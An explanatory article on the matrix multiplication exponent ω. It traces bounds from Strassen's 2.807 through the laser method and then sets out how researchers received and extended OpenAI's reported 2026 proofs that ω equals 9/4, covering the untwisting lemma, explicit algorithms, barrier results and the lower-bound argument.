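# How mathematicians and the press received OpenAI's proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4

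## What was the open question, and what answer did researchers expect?

Matrix multiplication combines two tables of numbers into a third. Machine learning, computer graphics and scientific computing rely heavily on it. The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω (omega), describes how quickly the work grows as the tables get larger. For more than half a century, mathematicians knew only that ω lay between 2 and an upper limit, which they slowly lowered from 2.81 to 2.37. Many expected ω to be 2. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published AI-generated proofs that ω is 9/4, or 2.25.

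### From eight multiplications to seven

Suppose one 2×2 matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and another has rows (e, f) and (g, h). Each entry of their product comes from multiplying the entries in a row of the first matrix by the matching entries in a column of the second and adding the results. The product's top row is (ae + bg, af + bh), and its bottom row is (ce + dg, cf + dh). This method takes eight multiplications and a few additions (Pietraho, 2022, *Fast matrix multiplication*).

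The same rule works for matrices of any size n. The product has n² entries, and each one takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, so the school method uses n³ multiplications in all and nearly as many additions. Doubling n makes the job about eight times as long. For centuries people assumed that n³ was the best anyone could do, according to Quanta Magazine (2021), and in 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove a small piece of that assumption, namely that the 2-by-2 case needs all eight multiplications. The proof would not come, because seven are enough. Strassen's seven products are:

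- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ and m₃ + m₅. The bottom row is m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. For example, m₃ + m₅ expands to af − ah + ah + bh, which simplifies to af + bh, the correct top-right entry.

For a single pair of 2-by-2 matrices, the method isn't worthwhile, since it saves one multiplication but needs 14 more additions and subtractions (18 instead of 4). It becomes useful when applied repeatedly to large matrices. Two large n-by-n matrices can each be cut into four blocks, with the eight letters now standing for blocks instead of numbers. The order of multiplication matters for matrices, but the formulas still hold because each of the seven products keeps the part from the first matrix on the left and the part from the second on the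 right. One large product therefore takes seven products of half the size, plus some additions. Each of those takes seven products of a quarter of the size, and so on. If n = 2^k, the blocks shrink to single numbers after k rounds, and the method has used 7^k multiplications instead of the school method's 8^k. In terms of n, 7^k is n^(log₂7), or about n^2.807.

The extra additions do not change this growth rate. Each round has seven times as many blocks to add as the round before, each a quarter of the size, so the additions also grow like n^2.807. The computer scientist Christopher Umans told Quanta Magazine that "multiplications are everything." For n a power of two, Strassen's method applied recursively down to single entries takes exactly 7n^(log₂7) − 6n² operations in total, and the school method takes 2n³ − n². At n = 512, the school method needs about 268 million operations and Strassen's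 needs 281 million. Strassen's method needs fewer at n = 1,024, and roughly a quarter as many for matrices with about a million rows. The factor of 7 in Strassen's formula affects where the two methods cross, but for large enough matrices the method with the smaller exponent always needs fewer operations.

### What the exponent measures

Strassen's discovery started a search that Quanta Magazine (2022) divides into two subfields. In the one relevant here, researchers study how the number of steps in the fastest possible method grows as n grows without limit. The record-holding methods in this subfield beat Strassen's only for matrices far too large to occur in practice.

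An exact statement of the question must specify what counts as a number and what counts as a step. The numbers belong to a field, which is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by anything except zero. The complex numbers form a field, and so does the two-element system of 0 and 1 in which 1 + 1 = 0. The whole numbers are not a field, because 1 divided by 2 is not a whole number. The calculation is described by an arithmetic circuit, a sequence of arithmetic operations in which each operation counts as one step, however many digits the numbers have. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines ω over a given field as the infimum of all powers ρ for which some method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in at most a constant times n^ρ operations.

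"Infimum" means the smallest value that the powers can approach, whether or not any method attains it. In *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, a post on their computational complexity blog, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) give an example of why the definition needs the word. Suppose someone found methods with exponents 2.1, 2.01, 2.001, and so on forever. None of these methods would be the best, but ω would be 2. They also warn that the exponent might differ between fields, which Bill Gasarch, who wrote the post, had thought unlikely before October 2026.

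Mathematicians prove an upper bound on ω by showing that some method multiplies n × n matrices with a number of arithmetic operations that grows no faster than a stated power of n. Strassen's method gives an upper bound of 2.807. They prove a lower bound by showing that no method in the arithmetic circuit model can use fewer than a stated number of operations. Determining ω exactly requires upper and lower bounds that are equal.

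### The records up to August 2026

Upper bounds fell quickly at first. By 1981 Arnold Schönhage had reached 2.522, and in 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method, first presented in 1987, with an exponent below 2.376. After that, progress almost stopped. François Le Gall, who held the record for some years, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the gains since 1987 were small and "extremely difficult to obtain".

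Nearly all of this later work uses the laser method, a technique Strassen introduced in the 1980s. It works with tensors, which here are three-dimensional arrays of numbers that encode problems such as matrix multiplication. The tensor for multiplying 2-by-2 matrices has 4 × 4 × 4 cells, each corresponding to one entry of the first matrix, one of the second and one of the product. A cell holds a 1 if multiplying the first two entries gives a term in the third, and a 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells hold a 1. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of multiplications that suffice to solve the problem it encodes, which is seven for 2-by-2 matrices.

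Finding the rank directly is infeasible for all but tiny matrices. It is unknown even for 3-by-3 matrices, as Alman, Duan and colleagues point out in *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024). Researchers instead start from a different tensor, designed by Coppersmith and Winograd, whose rank is very low for its size. They multiply many copies of it together, which keeps the rank low. Then they set chosen variables to zero until what remains is a large number of matrix multiplications with no variables in common. Setting variables to zero cannot raise the rank, so the whole batch of multiplications must have low rank too, and an inequality that Schönhage proved in 1981 turns this into an upper bound on ω. The difficulty is to discard as little as possible in the zeroing step, and most of the progress after 1990 consisted of ways to keep a little more.

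Alman and colleagues lowered the bound to 2.371339 by treating the three dimensions of the tensor differently from one another, where earlier methods had needed at least two of them to match. In August 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set the last record before OpenAI's with academic co-authors including Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who had both worked on the 2024 record. Their paper, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026), kept the 2024 method but improved the numerical optimization of its parameters. Every admissible choice of these parameters gives a valid upper bound on ω, and a better choice gives a lower one. Earlier solvers had handled about 25,000 parameters, but Dupont and colleagues optimized about 7 million with the kind of gradient-based search used to train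 neural networks. They then used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and revise programs, to improve the search itself, and reached a bound of 2.371177.

| Year | Who | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3737 |
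| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 |
| 2020 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.3728596 |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams, Xu, Xu and Zhou | 2.371552 |
| 2024 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| 2026 (August) | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 |

The bound fell by more than 0.43 between 1969 and 1990, but by less than 0.005 in the next 36 years. The August 2026 improvement lowered it by 0.000162, which for matrices with a million rows would mean about 0.2 per cent fewer operations if nothing else changed. Specialists still had reason to care, because each of these improvements tested how much further the laser method could lower the bound.

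### What was known from below

Any method for multiplying two n × n matrices has to produce n² entries, so the exponent ω cannot be smaller than 2. Until November 2026 nobody had proved a better lower bound.

Researchers did prove lower bounds on the number of multiplications. In 1999 Markus Bläser showed that the rank of n-by-n matrix multiplication is at least 2.5n² − 3n over any field. Landsberg (2012), in *New lower bounds for the rank of matrix multiplication*, raised the leading term to 3n², but only over the complex numbers. Landsberg's result is a family of bounds, one for each whole number p below n. Setting p = 1 gives Bläser's formula. Larger values of p bring the coefficient of n² closer to 3, but the correction also grows quickly with p, so the new bounds exceed Bläser's only for n above 84. Alex Massarenti and Emanuele Raviolo, in *On the rank of n × n matrix multiplication*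 (2012), reduced the correction but did not change the leading coefficient of 3.

For matrices with 1,000 rows, Bläser's theorem guarantees that every method needs about 2.5 million multiplications. The school method uses a billion. But a lower bound that is a constant multiple of n² cannot show that the exponent is above 2, however large the constant. For example, 3n² equals n^2.159 when n is 1,000 and n^2.040 when n is a trillion. The excess over 2 is log 3 divided by log n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. A method that used 4n² operations for every n would be consistent with both Bläser's and Landsberg's bounds, and its exponent would be 2. To prove that ω is larger than 2, one has to show that the number of operations grows at least as fast as n² times a fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. Even a bound of n² log n, which Ran Raz proved for circuits that multiply only by constants of limited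 size, is not enough, because a logarithm grows more slowly than any such power.

In *New lower bounds for the border rank of matrix multiplication*, Landsberg and Ottaviani (2011) remark that lower bounds are considered difficult throughout complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require), not only for matrix multiplication. They cite a textbook whose chapter on circuit lower bounds is subtitled "Complexity theory's Waterloo". Lower bounds are harder to prove than upper bounds because they must rule out every better method, including those nobody has thought of, while an upper bound needs only one good method. Landsberg and Ottaviani proved theirs by finding polynomial equations that hold for every tensor that can be computed with few enough multiplications, then checking that the equations fail for matrix multiplication. The strategy is sound, but the equations they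 found cannot prove a lower bound beyond a small multiple of n².

### Why many expected ω = 2

If ω were 2, multiplying two large matrices would take hardly longer than adding them. *Finite matrix multiplication algorithms from infinite groups* (2024) calls the idea that ω = 2 "a somewhat surprising folklore conjecture", meaning that it circulated in the field without being credited to any one author. Henry Cohn, Robert Kleinberg, Balázs Szegedy and Christopher Umans put it more firmly in 2005, writing in the introduction to *Group-theoretic Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication* that it was "widely believed that ω=2". Alman and colleagues explain that no lower bound above 2 was known, "leading many to optimistically conjecture" that ω is 2.

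"Optimistically" seems the right word, because these are statements by people who design fast algorithms, and no poll of the field supports them. The absence of a lower bound is also weak evidence, since lower bounds are so hard to prove in general. Still, some history supported the expectation that the exponent was 2. Eight multiplications had looked necessary but turned out not to be, and the upper bound had kept falling since then, though sometimes only in the sixth decimal place. The records also didn't look like final values, while 2 did. Gasarch observed in October 2026 that none of the records was "a pretty candidate for the true exponent".

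The more substantial ground was that researchers had drawn up definite plans for reaching 2. The best known came from Cohn and Umans, who proposed in 2003 to multiply matrices by way of groups. A group is a collection of elements that one can combine in pairs and always undo, such as the different ways of shuffling a pack of cards. One attaches the entries of the first matrix to some elements of the group and the entries of the second matrix to others, and multiplies the two resulting sums out term by term, much as one multiplies polynomials. If three chosen subsets of the group satisfy a condition called the triple product property, the terms that make up each entry of the matrix product all land on one group element, and no stray terms land there with them. A Fourier transform then splits the multiplication in the group into several smaller matrix multiplications, of sizes d₁, d₂ and so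 on, where the squares of these sizes add up to the number of elements in the group. For n-by-n matrices the outcome is the inequality

n^ω ≤ d₁^ω + d₂^ω + …

and a group with small enough pieces on the right forces ω down.

Cohn and colleagues were the first to use this plan to get an exponent below 3. Their opening example uses a group of about 48 million elements to multiply 544-by-544 matrices. The smaller pieces are at most 2-by-2, and the inequality gives ω < 2.9088. Better groups lowered the bound to 2.48 and then 2.41, but Coppersmith and Winograd's bound was still lower. The paper was influential because of two conjectures, one combinatorial and one algebraic, either of which would have implied ω = 2.

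The combinatorial conjecture is about puzzles. Fill a grid with the digits 1, 2 and 3, and treat the positions of the 1s in each row as one jigsaw piece, those of the 2s as a second and those of the 3s as a third. The grid is a uniquely solvable puzzle if the pieces fit back together into full rows, without overlap, in only one way. A stricter version of the rule defines a strong puzzle, and a strong puzzle with many rows yields a good group for multiplying matrices. If strong puzzles k columns wide can have about C^k rows, then for every whole number m from 3 upwards

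ω ≤ 3(log m − log C) / log(m − 1).

Cohn and colleagues could prove that C is at least 2^(2/3), about 1.59, and with m = 6 the formula then gives 2.48. A simple count of the available pieces shows that C cannot exceed 3/2^(2/3), about 1.89. Cohn and colleagues conjectured that strong puzzles reach this limit. With that value and m = 3, the formula gives exactly 2. The conjecture was reasonable because Coppersmith and Winograd's work already contained a proof, in different terms, that ordinary puzzles reach the limit.

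The guess that strong puzzles could bring the exponent down to 2 was wrong. As *Matrix Multiplication* (2023) recounts, the bounds they give stay some fixed distance above 2. This did little to weaken the belief that the exponent is 2. Researchers kept looking for suitable groups in *Which groups are amenable to proving exponent two for matrix multiplication?* (2017) and in the 2024 work on infinite groups.

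*Matrix multiplication via matrix groups* (2022) points out that the basic inequality in the group approach is always consistent with ω = 2. When ω is 2, the right-hand side is the sum of the squares of the sizes, which equals the number of elements in the group. The triple product property forces that number to be at least n², so the inequality holds for every group. Researchers could therefore try group after group and fail to prove ω = 2 without ever finding evidence against it, which may have helped keep the hope alive.

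### What the barriers ruled out

From 2015 onwards, several teams also proved limits on the methods themselves, which a cautious reader might have taken as a warning. Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and Le Gall showed that the laser method, applied to the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor behind the best records, can never yield a bound below 2.3078. Later theorems covered far wider families of methods but reached weaker conclusions. Alman and colleagues summarise them as showing that even major generalisations of the known approaches cannot prove ω = 2. By their account, everyone who worked on these algorithms in the decade before 2024 was trying to close the gap between 2.37 and 2.3078.

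A barrier of this kind is a theorem about the limits of a technique. It is not a lower bound on ω, because a different technique might do better. Even taken together, the barrier theorems were consistent both with the belief that ω = 2 and the field needed a new idea, and with the suspicion that the methods were failing because ω was greater than 2.

In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, a newsletter article on the November proof, Maier (2026) suggests that a true value of ω above 2 would explain why decades of methods stalled near 2.37. That seems at most half right. The true value is 2.25, well below 2.37 and also below 2.3078, so the stall came from the old technique's own shortcomings. The true value explains only why no replacement could ever have reached 2.

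In a preprint dated 2 October 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers. On 24 November 2026, it published the matching lower bound, which shows that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. At the same time, it published a version of the result in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

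## How did algebraists respond to the October proof that 9/4 can be reached?

Specialists quickly accepted the bound and began rewriting its proof. By 9 November 2026, less than five weeks after OpenAI made the proof public, mathematicians and computer scientists had written at least eight papers that simplified or extended it. Some of these researchers, including Jeroen Zuiddam and Vladimir Lysikov, had earlier helped prove limits on the older methods.

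The 9/4 manuscript was the last of three. According to Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, OpenAI's first preprint improved the old record only slightly, through a more elaborate analysis of the laser method. The second, from late September, brought the bound below 2.258. The third is dated 2 October, and OpenAI released it on 6 October in a collection of AI-generated results on more than 300 problems. (Maier mistakenly gives the manuscript's date as the release date.) Li, of Columbia University, argues that the main advance is a single new technique. The September preprint already used it, and the final manuscript applied it to a better family of tensors, those that encode polynomial multiplication.

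### Six products for five multiplications

Multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients term by term takes ab multiplications. But the product has only a + b − 1 coefficients, so its values at a + b − 1 different points determine it. One can therefore evaluate both polynomials at those points, multiply the two values at each point and reconstruct the product from the results. Evaluating and reconstructing use only additions and multiplications by fixed constants, which do not affect the exponent, so only the a + b − 1 multiplications of paired values count.

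Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, work through a small case. Let f = f₀ + f₁t and g = g₀ + g₁t + g₂t² + g₃t³. Five multiplications give the five coefficients of fg:

- f₀g₀
- f₁g₀ + f₀g₁
- f₁g₁ + f₀g₂
- f₁g₂ + f₀g₃
- f₁g₃

If we now replace g₁ and g₂ by εg₁ and εg₂ and divide the middle coefficient by ε, the five results approach f₀g₀, f₁g₀, f₁g₁ + f₀g₂, f₀g₃ and f₁g₃ as ε shrinks to zero. These contain six products that are useful for multiplying matrices, but computing them takes only five multiplications. A standard argument due to Dario Bini removes the small error without changing the exponent.

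Four of the six products come from multiplying the column (f₀, f₁) by the row (g₀, g₃). The other two form the dot product of (f₀, f₁) with (g₂, g₁). Both are small matrix multiplications. Call the number of products that the school method needs the volume of a matrix multiplication, so that the volumes here are 4 and 2, and the volume for two n-by-n matrices is n³. A recipe that achieves volume v with r multiplications gives

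ω ≤ 3 log r / log v.

Strassen's recipe has v = 8 and r = 7, which gives an exponent of 2.807. If one could add the volumes 4 and 2, then v = 6 and r = 5 would give 2.695, which is better than Strassen's.

Before 2026 nobody knew how to add the two pieces. They share the input f, so they are not independent problems. They also do not fit together into one larger matrix multiplication, because f is a column in one and a row in the other. Coppersmith and Winograd had met the same conflict in a tensor that Strassen studied in 1987. Li explains that the laser method got around it only by giving up part of the possible gain.

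### How to separate a shared input

OpenAI's new technique, which Li calls the untwisting lemma, removes the conflict. It applies to a group of problems that share one input and are all of the same kind, even if the shared input plays a different role in each. Given many copies of the group, one can extract a single large problem whose volume is the sum of the volumes of the problems in the group, without increasing the exponent.

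*Polynomial Separation of a Shared Tensor Leg and Matrix Multiplication* (Lü, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose a group of M problems shares one input, and each problem should have its own. Houxi Lü encodes M separate inputs as the values of one polynomial at M different points, and each problem uses the value at its own point. This turns 2M − 1 copies of the group into M independent problems, each with M times the volume of one original problem, or as much as the whole group. Each independent problem therefore requires about two copies of the group, but this factor of two becomes negligible when one applies the construction to large tensor powers. OpenAI's own version needed 5M copies, which leads to the same exponent.

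The untwisting lemma is powerful even without polynomials. In Strassen's 1987 tensor, the inputs are two numbers x₀ and y₀ and two lists x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ, and the outputs are the n sums x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀. The volume is 2n. Multiplying x₀ + εxᵢ by y₀ + εyᵢ, subtracting x₀y₀ and dividing by ε gives the i-th sum, with an error that vanishes as ε goes to 0. Computing all n sums this way takes only n + 1 multiplications. Strassen extracted a bound of 2.479 from this tensor. With the lemma and n = 3, the same tensor gives 3 log 4 / log 6, or about 2.3211, as Li points out and Doğan and colleagues do too. That beats every record set with the laser method, including the one from August 2026, and all the ingredients except the lemma had been available for almost forty years.

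Li gives another sign that the technique is useful beyond this bound. In 2013 Cohn and Umans defined a second exponent, for problems that use the same products as matrix multiplication but allow any non-zero coefficients on them. They could prove only that the two exponents are not too far apart. The untwisting lemma shows in a few lines that they are equal.

### Where 9/4 comes from

Doğan and colleagues at LMU Munich give the shortest derivation of the final number. Let P(a, b) be the volume of matrix multiplication that one can extract per copy from the problem of multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients. (Their exact definition takes a supremum over all ways of extracting it, and allows extra matrix multiplications to be borrowed and returned.) Multiplying one number by b numbers is already a matrix multiplication, so P(1, b) = b. The order of the polynomials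 doesn't matter, so P(a, b) = P(b, a). The rest of the derivation uses two inequalities.

One is a generalisation of the six-for-five example:

P(a, 3b + a − 1) ≥ 3P(a, b).

When a polynomial with 3b + a − 1 coefficients is multiplied by f, its lowest b and highest b coefficients give two separate products with f, with a gap of b unused places between them in the result. A third problem fits into this gap, using the remaining coefficients and ε. It has the same tensor as the other two, with an input and the output exchanged, so it is worth as much as each of them. With a = 2 and b = 1, the inequality gives P(2, 4) ≥ 6, as before.

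The other inequality is

2P(a, b) ≥ P(a, b − 1) + P(a, b + 1).

It holds because two multiplications of f by polynomials with b coefficients can replace one by a polynomial with b + 1 coefficients and one by a polynomial with b − 1. Let h be the longer polynomial and k the shorter. Split h into h₁ + t·h₂, and multiply f by g₁ = h₁ − t·k/ε and by g₂ = h₂ + k/ε. Then f·g₁ + t·f·g₂ is exactly f·h, and ε·f·g₂ approaches f·k as ε shrinks.

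This second inequality means that P has diminishing returns: as b grows, each additional coefficient adds no more than the one before. Yet P at least triples as b goes from a to 4a − 1. Those 3a − 1 steps together add at least 2P(a, a), so the first of them, being the largest, adds more than a fraction 2/(3a) of P(a, a). Lengthening the other polynomial by one coefficient adds at least the same fraction again. When a rises to a + 1, P(a, a) therefore grows by a factor of at least (1 + 2/(3a))², which is more than (1 + 1/a)^(4/3). Since P(1, 1) = 1, multiplying these factors together gives

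P(a, a) ≥ a^(4/3).

The product of two n-by-n matrices has volume n³, so a volume of a^(4/3) is enough for n = a^(4/9). This takes 2a − 1 multiplications, where a = n^(9/4). The factor of two doesn't affect the exponent as a grows, so ω ≤ 9/4.

The exponent approaches 9/4 very slowly as the matrices grow. Amanov and colleagues express the result as a way to multiply matrices with a⁸ rows using about (2a − 1)¹⁸ multiplications. With a = 1,000, this gives an exponent of 2.476, which is worse than Coppersmith and Winograd's. With a = 1,000,000, it gives 2.363, which would beat the August record, but the matrices would have 10⁴⁸ rows.

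### Strassen's asymptotic spectrum

OpenAI's proof reached the same inequalities more abstractly, using a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) describes his approach as putting matrix multiplication and all other bilinear problems (those whose answers are sums of products of one input with another) into a common framework.

The theory's basic object, a spectral point, is a function that assigns every tensor a non-negative number, subject to four rules. A single multiplication has value 1. The value of two independent problems side by side is the sum of their values. The value of a tensor product of two problems, which is how large matrix multiplications are built from small ones, is the product of their values. And if one problem can be reduced to another by linear operations on the inputs and outputs, its value cannot be larger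 than the other's. The asymptotic spectrum is the collection of all such functions.

Spectral points, which assign a number to each problem, are useful because of Strassen's duality theorem. Many copies of one problem can be reduced to equally many copies of another, with negligible overhead, exactly when no spectral point assigns a larger number to the first than to the second. It follows that 2^ω is the largest number that any spectral point assigns to 2-by-2 matrix multiplication, so to prove ω ≤ 9/4 it is enough to show that this number is at most 2^(9/4). OpenAI did this by deriving the diminishing-returns and tripling inequalities for an arbitrary spectral point.

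With the theorem, nobody has to work out in which order to apply the conversions. There are infinitely many of them, and Amanov and colleagues say that finding the best combination by hand "seems a daunting task". But a proof of this kind shows that fast methods exist without constructing one.

### Explicit algorithms

At the end of October, two computer scientists turned the argument into methods that one could in principle write down. Amir Shpilka did so in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), dated 27 October, and Rafael Pass in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), whose 30 October version calls OpenAI's result "a recent breakthrough". Pass replaces the asymptotic spectrum with a construction that a reader can follow from first principles.

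Pass starts with c + 1 polynomials, P₁ to P₍c₊₁₎, all to be multiplied by the same polynomial A. Pass multiplies A by the c differences Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, where z is the variable and each difference is just one coefficient longer than the original polynomials. When the c results are shifted and added, everything cancels except A·P₁ at one end and A·P₍c₊₁₎ at the other, and from A·P₁ one recovers all the other products in turn. If c is large enough, the cancellation also leaves a gap between the two ends where one more product fits, as in OpenAI's construction, so c multiplications yield c + 2 products.

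That saving has to outweigh the cost of the longer polynomials. By applying the trick in many variables at once and repeating it, Pass can get as close as desired to the exponent

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, which is below the August record, and with c = 100 it is 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms tends to 3/2, so the exponent tends to 3/2 times 3/2, or 9/4. The result is a fixed recipe for multiplying matrices of blocks, applied recursively like Strassen's. It uses only whole-number arithmetic, whereas OpenAI's theorem assumes exact arithmetic with complex numbers. Pass describes the algorithm as "galactic" because the constant factors in its running time are so large that it would save time only on matrices bigger than anyone will ever need.

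Others reworked different parts of the proof. Doğan and colleagues list a paper by Filmus that gets the 9/4 bound from the classical tools of the laser method. Filmus had earlier helped to prove the 2.3078 barrier for that method. Uznański and Song studied matrices that are not square, as did Amanov and colleagues, who showed, for instance, that one can multiply an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix in about n⁴ operations, with an exponent arbitrarily close to 4. No method could have an exponent below 4, because the product has n⁴ entries.

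### Who proved it over every field?

OpenAI's October theorem covered the complex numbers but left open fields of positive characteristic (those where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0), such as the two-element field. OpenAI's bound for all fields was much weaker, about 2.371055.

Lü's paper, dated 9 October, three days after the release, is the earliest of the dated extensions. OpenAI had separated the shared input with a form of Fourier transform. Lü instead used polynomial values, which avoids the need for roots of unity and division by factorials, either of which can fail in positive characteristic. Lü then checked that the rest of OpenAI's argument does not depend on the characteristic either. In the acknowledgements, Lü thanks two AI models, GPT 6.1 Sol and Deepseek V4.1 Flash, for closing a gap in an earlier proof and checking the final one. Maier's description of the paper as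 a reproduction "by human researchers" is therefore only partly accurate.

Lü stated the theorem for algebraically closed fields, in which every non-constant polynomial has a root. Extending it to all fields is routine. A recipe over a field's algebraic closure uses only finitely many constants, so each of its multiplications can be replaced by a fixed number of multiplications in the field itself. That number stays the same when the recipe is applied recursively, so the exponent does not change.

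Amanov and colleagues stated and proved the bound for every field on 22 October. By 25 October, a separate project on the code-sharing site GitHub also had a proof for all fields, which its author had checked in Lean. Gasarch linked to it that day but had not checked it. Doğan and colleagues published another proof for every field on 9 November, also with a Lean version. Lü has the best claim to priority, since Lü's paper of 9 October contains all the hard steps, but the paper by Amanov and colleagues was the first of these dated papers to state the theorem in full.

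### A barrier at 9/4

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no cleverer use of the same ingredients could bring the exponent below 9/4. Those ingredients are fast polynomial multiplication, the separation of shared inputs, the two conversions behind the inequalities for P, and the usual rules for combining such steps.

The proof constructs a function, F\*, that is consistent with all of these ingredients. It assigns the value n^(9/4) to the multiplication of two n-by-n matrices and the value r to r separate multiplications. If someone combines the ingredients, in any order and any number of times, into a method that multiplies n-by-n matrices with r multiplications, every step must be consistent with F\*, so r must be at least n^(9/4). The theorem covers rectangular matrices in the same way.

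Like the earlier barriers, this one is not a lower bound on ω, because F\* need only be consistent with the conversions on the list. If someone found a new conversion that contradicted F\*, F\* would not be valid for all tensors, and the barrier would not apply to methods that used the new conversion. The October proof had just got past the 2.3078 barrier by using other tensors and a technique that the barrier theorem does not cover.

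Amanov and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether F\* agrees with a true spectral point on the relevant tensors, and that if it did, ω would be exactly 9/4. The November result implies that some spectral point assigns the value 2^(9/4) to 2-by-2 matrix multiplication, though that point need not be F\*.

In October there were also reasons to think that polynomials might lead to a better bound. An earlier and more general kind of barrier compares how many multiplications a tensor takes with how many independent multiplications can be extracted from it. The larger the gap, the further above 2 the tensor's best possible bound must stay. For the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors, Li notes, this rules out anything below 2.16805, even with the untwisting lemma. But multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes 2*a* − 1 multiplications, and at least *a* can be extracted, so for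 large *a* the gap is too small to matter in the exponent. Li concluded that no known barrier prevented this family of tensors as a whole from reaching ω = 2. That is compatible with the theorem about F\*, which restricts only particular conversions of the tensors. Before the November proof, a specialist could reasonably have expected either a further improvement or none.

### Gasarch's "pretty" number

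Gasarch leaned towards no further improvement, for a less technical reason. In the 25 October post on the blog he shares with Fortnow, he argued that 2.25 is "a very pretty number" and so a plausible final answer. He compared the drop from 2.37, which cut the distance between the previous bound and 2 by about a third, with Bob Beamon's long jump at the 1968 Olympics, which raised the world record from 8.35 to 8.90 metres in one attempt.

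The prettiness of 9/4 is weak evidence that it is optimal, and Gasarch's own post contains counterexamples. Since 1976, the best known method for one version of the travelling salesman problem had guaranteed a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. Some researchers thought 1.5 was the true limit until a team lowered it by 1/10³⁶ in 2020. About n log n steps also looked like a natural limit for multiplying two n-digit binary numbers, but OpenAI's October release improved on it very slightly. The barrier theorem, published three days before the post, was a better reason to suspect that 9/4 was special, though Gasarch did not mention it.

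Beamon's record lasted 23 years. Gasarch joked that since the competitors were now made of silicon, the next improvement in matrix multiplication might take 23 days, and that if none came by then he would believe 2.25 was optimal. Counted from the post, the deadline passed on 17 November. A week later, OpenAI published its proof that no improvement is possible.

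## How does the November proof rule out anything faster?

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, a 111-page preprint. Its main theorem is that ω equals 9/4 over every field, although Gasarch had warned that the exponent might vary between fields. The preprint also proves that, for every n ≥ 2, no arithmetic circuit can compute the product of two n-by-n matrices with fewer than n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, however many additions it uses. The product has n² entries, and Maier quotes the paper's remark that 9/4 exceeds this exponent of 2 "by exactly one quarter".

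The proof is by contradiction. If someone had a method with an exponent below 9/4, they could use it to check lists for duplicates faster than is possible.

### The minimum for a given size

When n is 10,000, n^(9/4) is a billion, so every circuit needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions. The product has 100 million entries, so this is an average of at least five operations per entry.

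| Rows (n) | Entries in the product (n²) | Proved minimum (n^(9/4)/2, rounded up) | School method (n³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 16 | 256 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 500 million | 1 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | about 16 trillion | 1 million trillion |

The bound is weak for small matrices. In the 2-by-2 case it shows only that at least three multiplications are needed, while Strassen's seven are the fewest possible for a method of that kind. The bound does not exceed n² until n is above 16. After that, its ratio to n² doubles every time n grows sixteenfold and increases without limit, whereas the older lower bounds of 2.5n² and 3n² are fixed multiples of n².

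*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from Go Check Yourself, a website that re-runs computer-checked proofs, describes the counted operations as "nonlinear gates". Multiplying by a fixed constant therefore isn't counted either, only multiplications and divisions in which both operands involve the matrix entries.

The minimum number of multiplications for each matrix size follows from the value of ω by a short argument, which also explains the factor of one half. Suppose a recipe like Strassen's multiplied n-by-n matrices with r multiplications, each multiplying a combination of the first matrix's entries by a combination of the second's. Applied recursively to blocks, the recipe would have the exponent log r / log n. No such exponent can be below 9/4, so r is at least n^(9/4).

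A general circuit may also multiply expressions that mix entries of both matrices. But each entry of the answer is a sum of terms that contain one entry from each matrix, so only those terms matter. In the product (p + q)(p′ + q′), where p and p′ come from the first matrix and q and q′ from the second, the useful part is pq′ + p′q, which is two multiplications of Strassen's kind. A circuit with s multiplications therefore yields a recipe with at most 2s, and 2s must be at least n^(9/4).

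Division does not help either. Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from such a calculation when the field is infinite, and for matrix multiplication each division becomes at most one multiplication. A finite field is contained in an infinite one to which the theorem also applies, so the bound holds for finite fields too.

For algorithms of Strassen's kind, the lower bound therefore holds without the factor of one half. Such an algorithm needs at least a billion multiplications for matrices with 10,000 rows, whereas Bläser's 1999 theorem proved a minimum of about 250 million. The new bound is higher than Bläser's for matrices with 34 or more rows.

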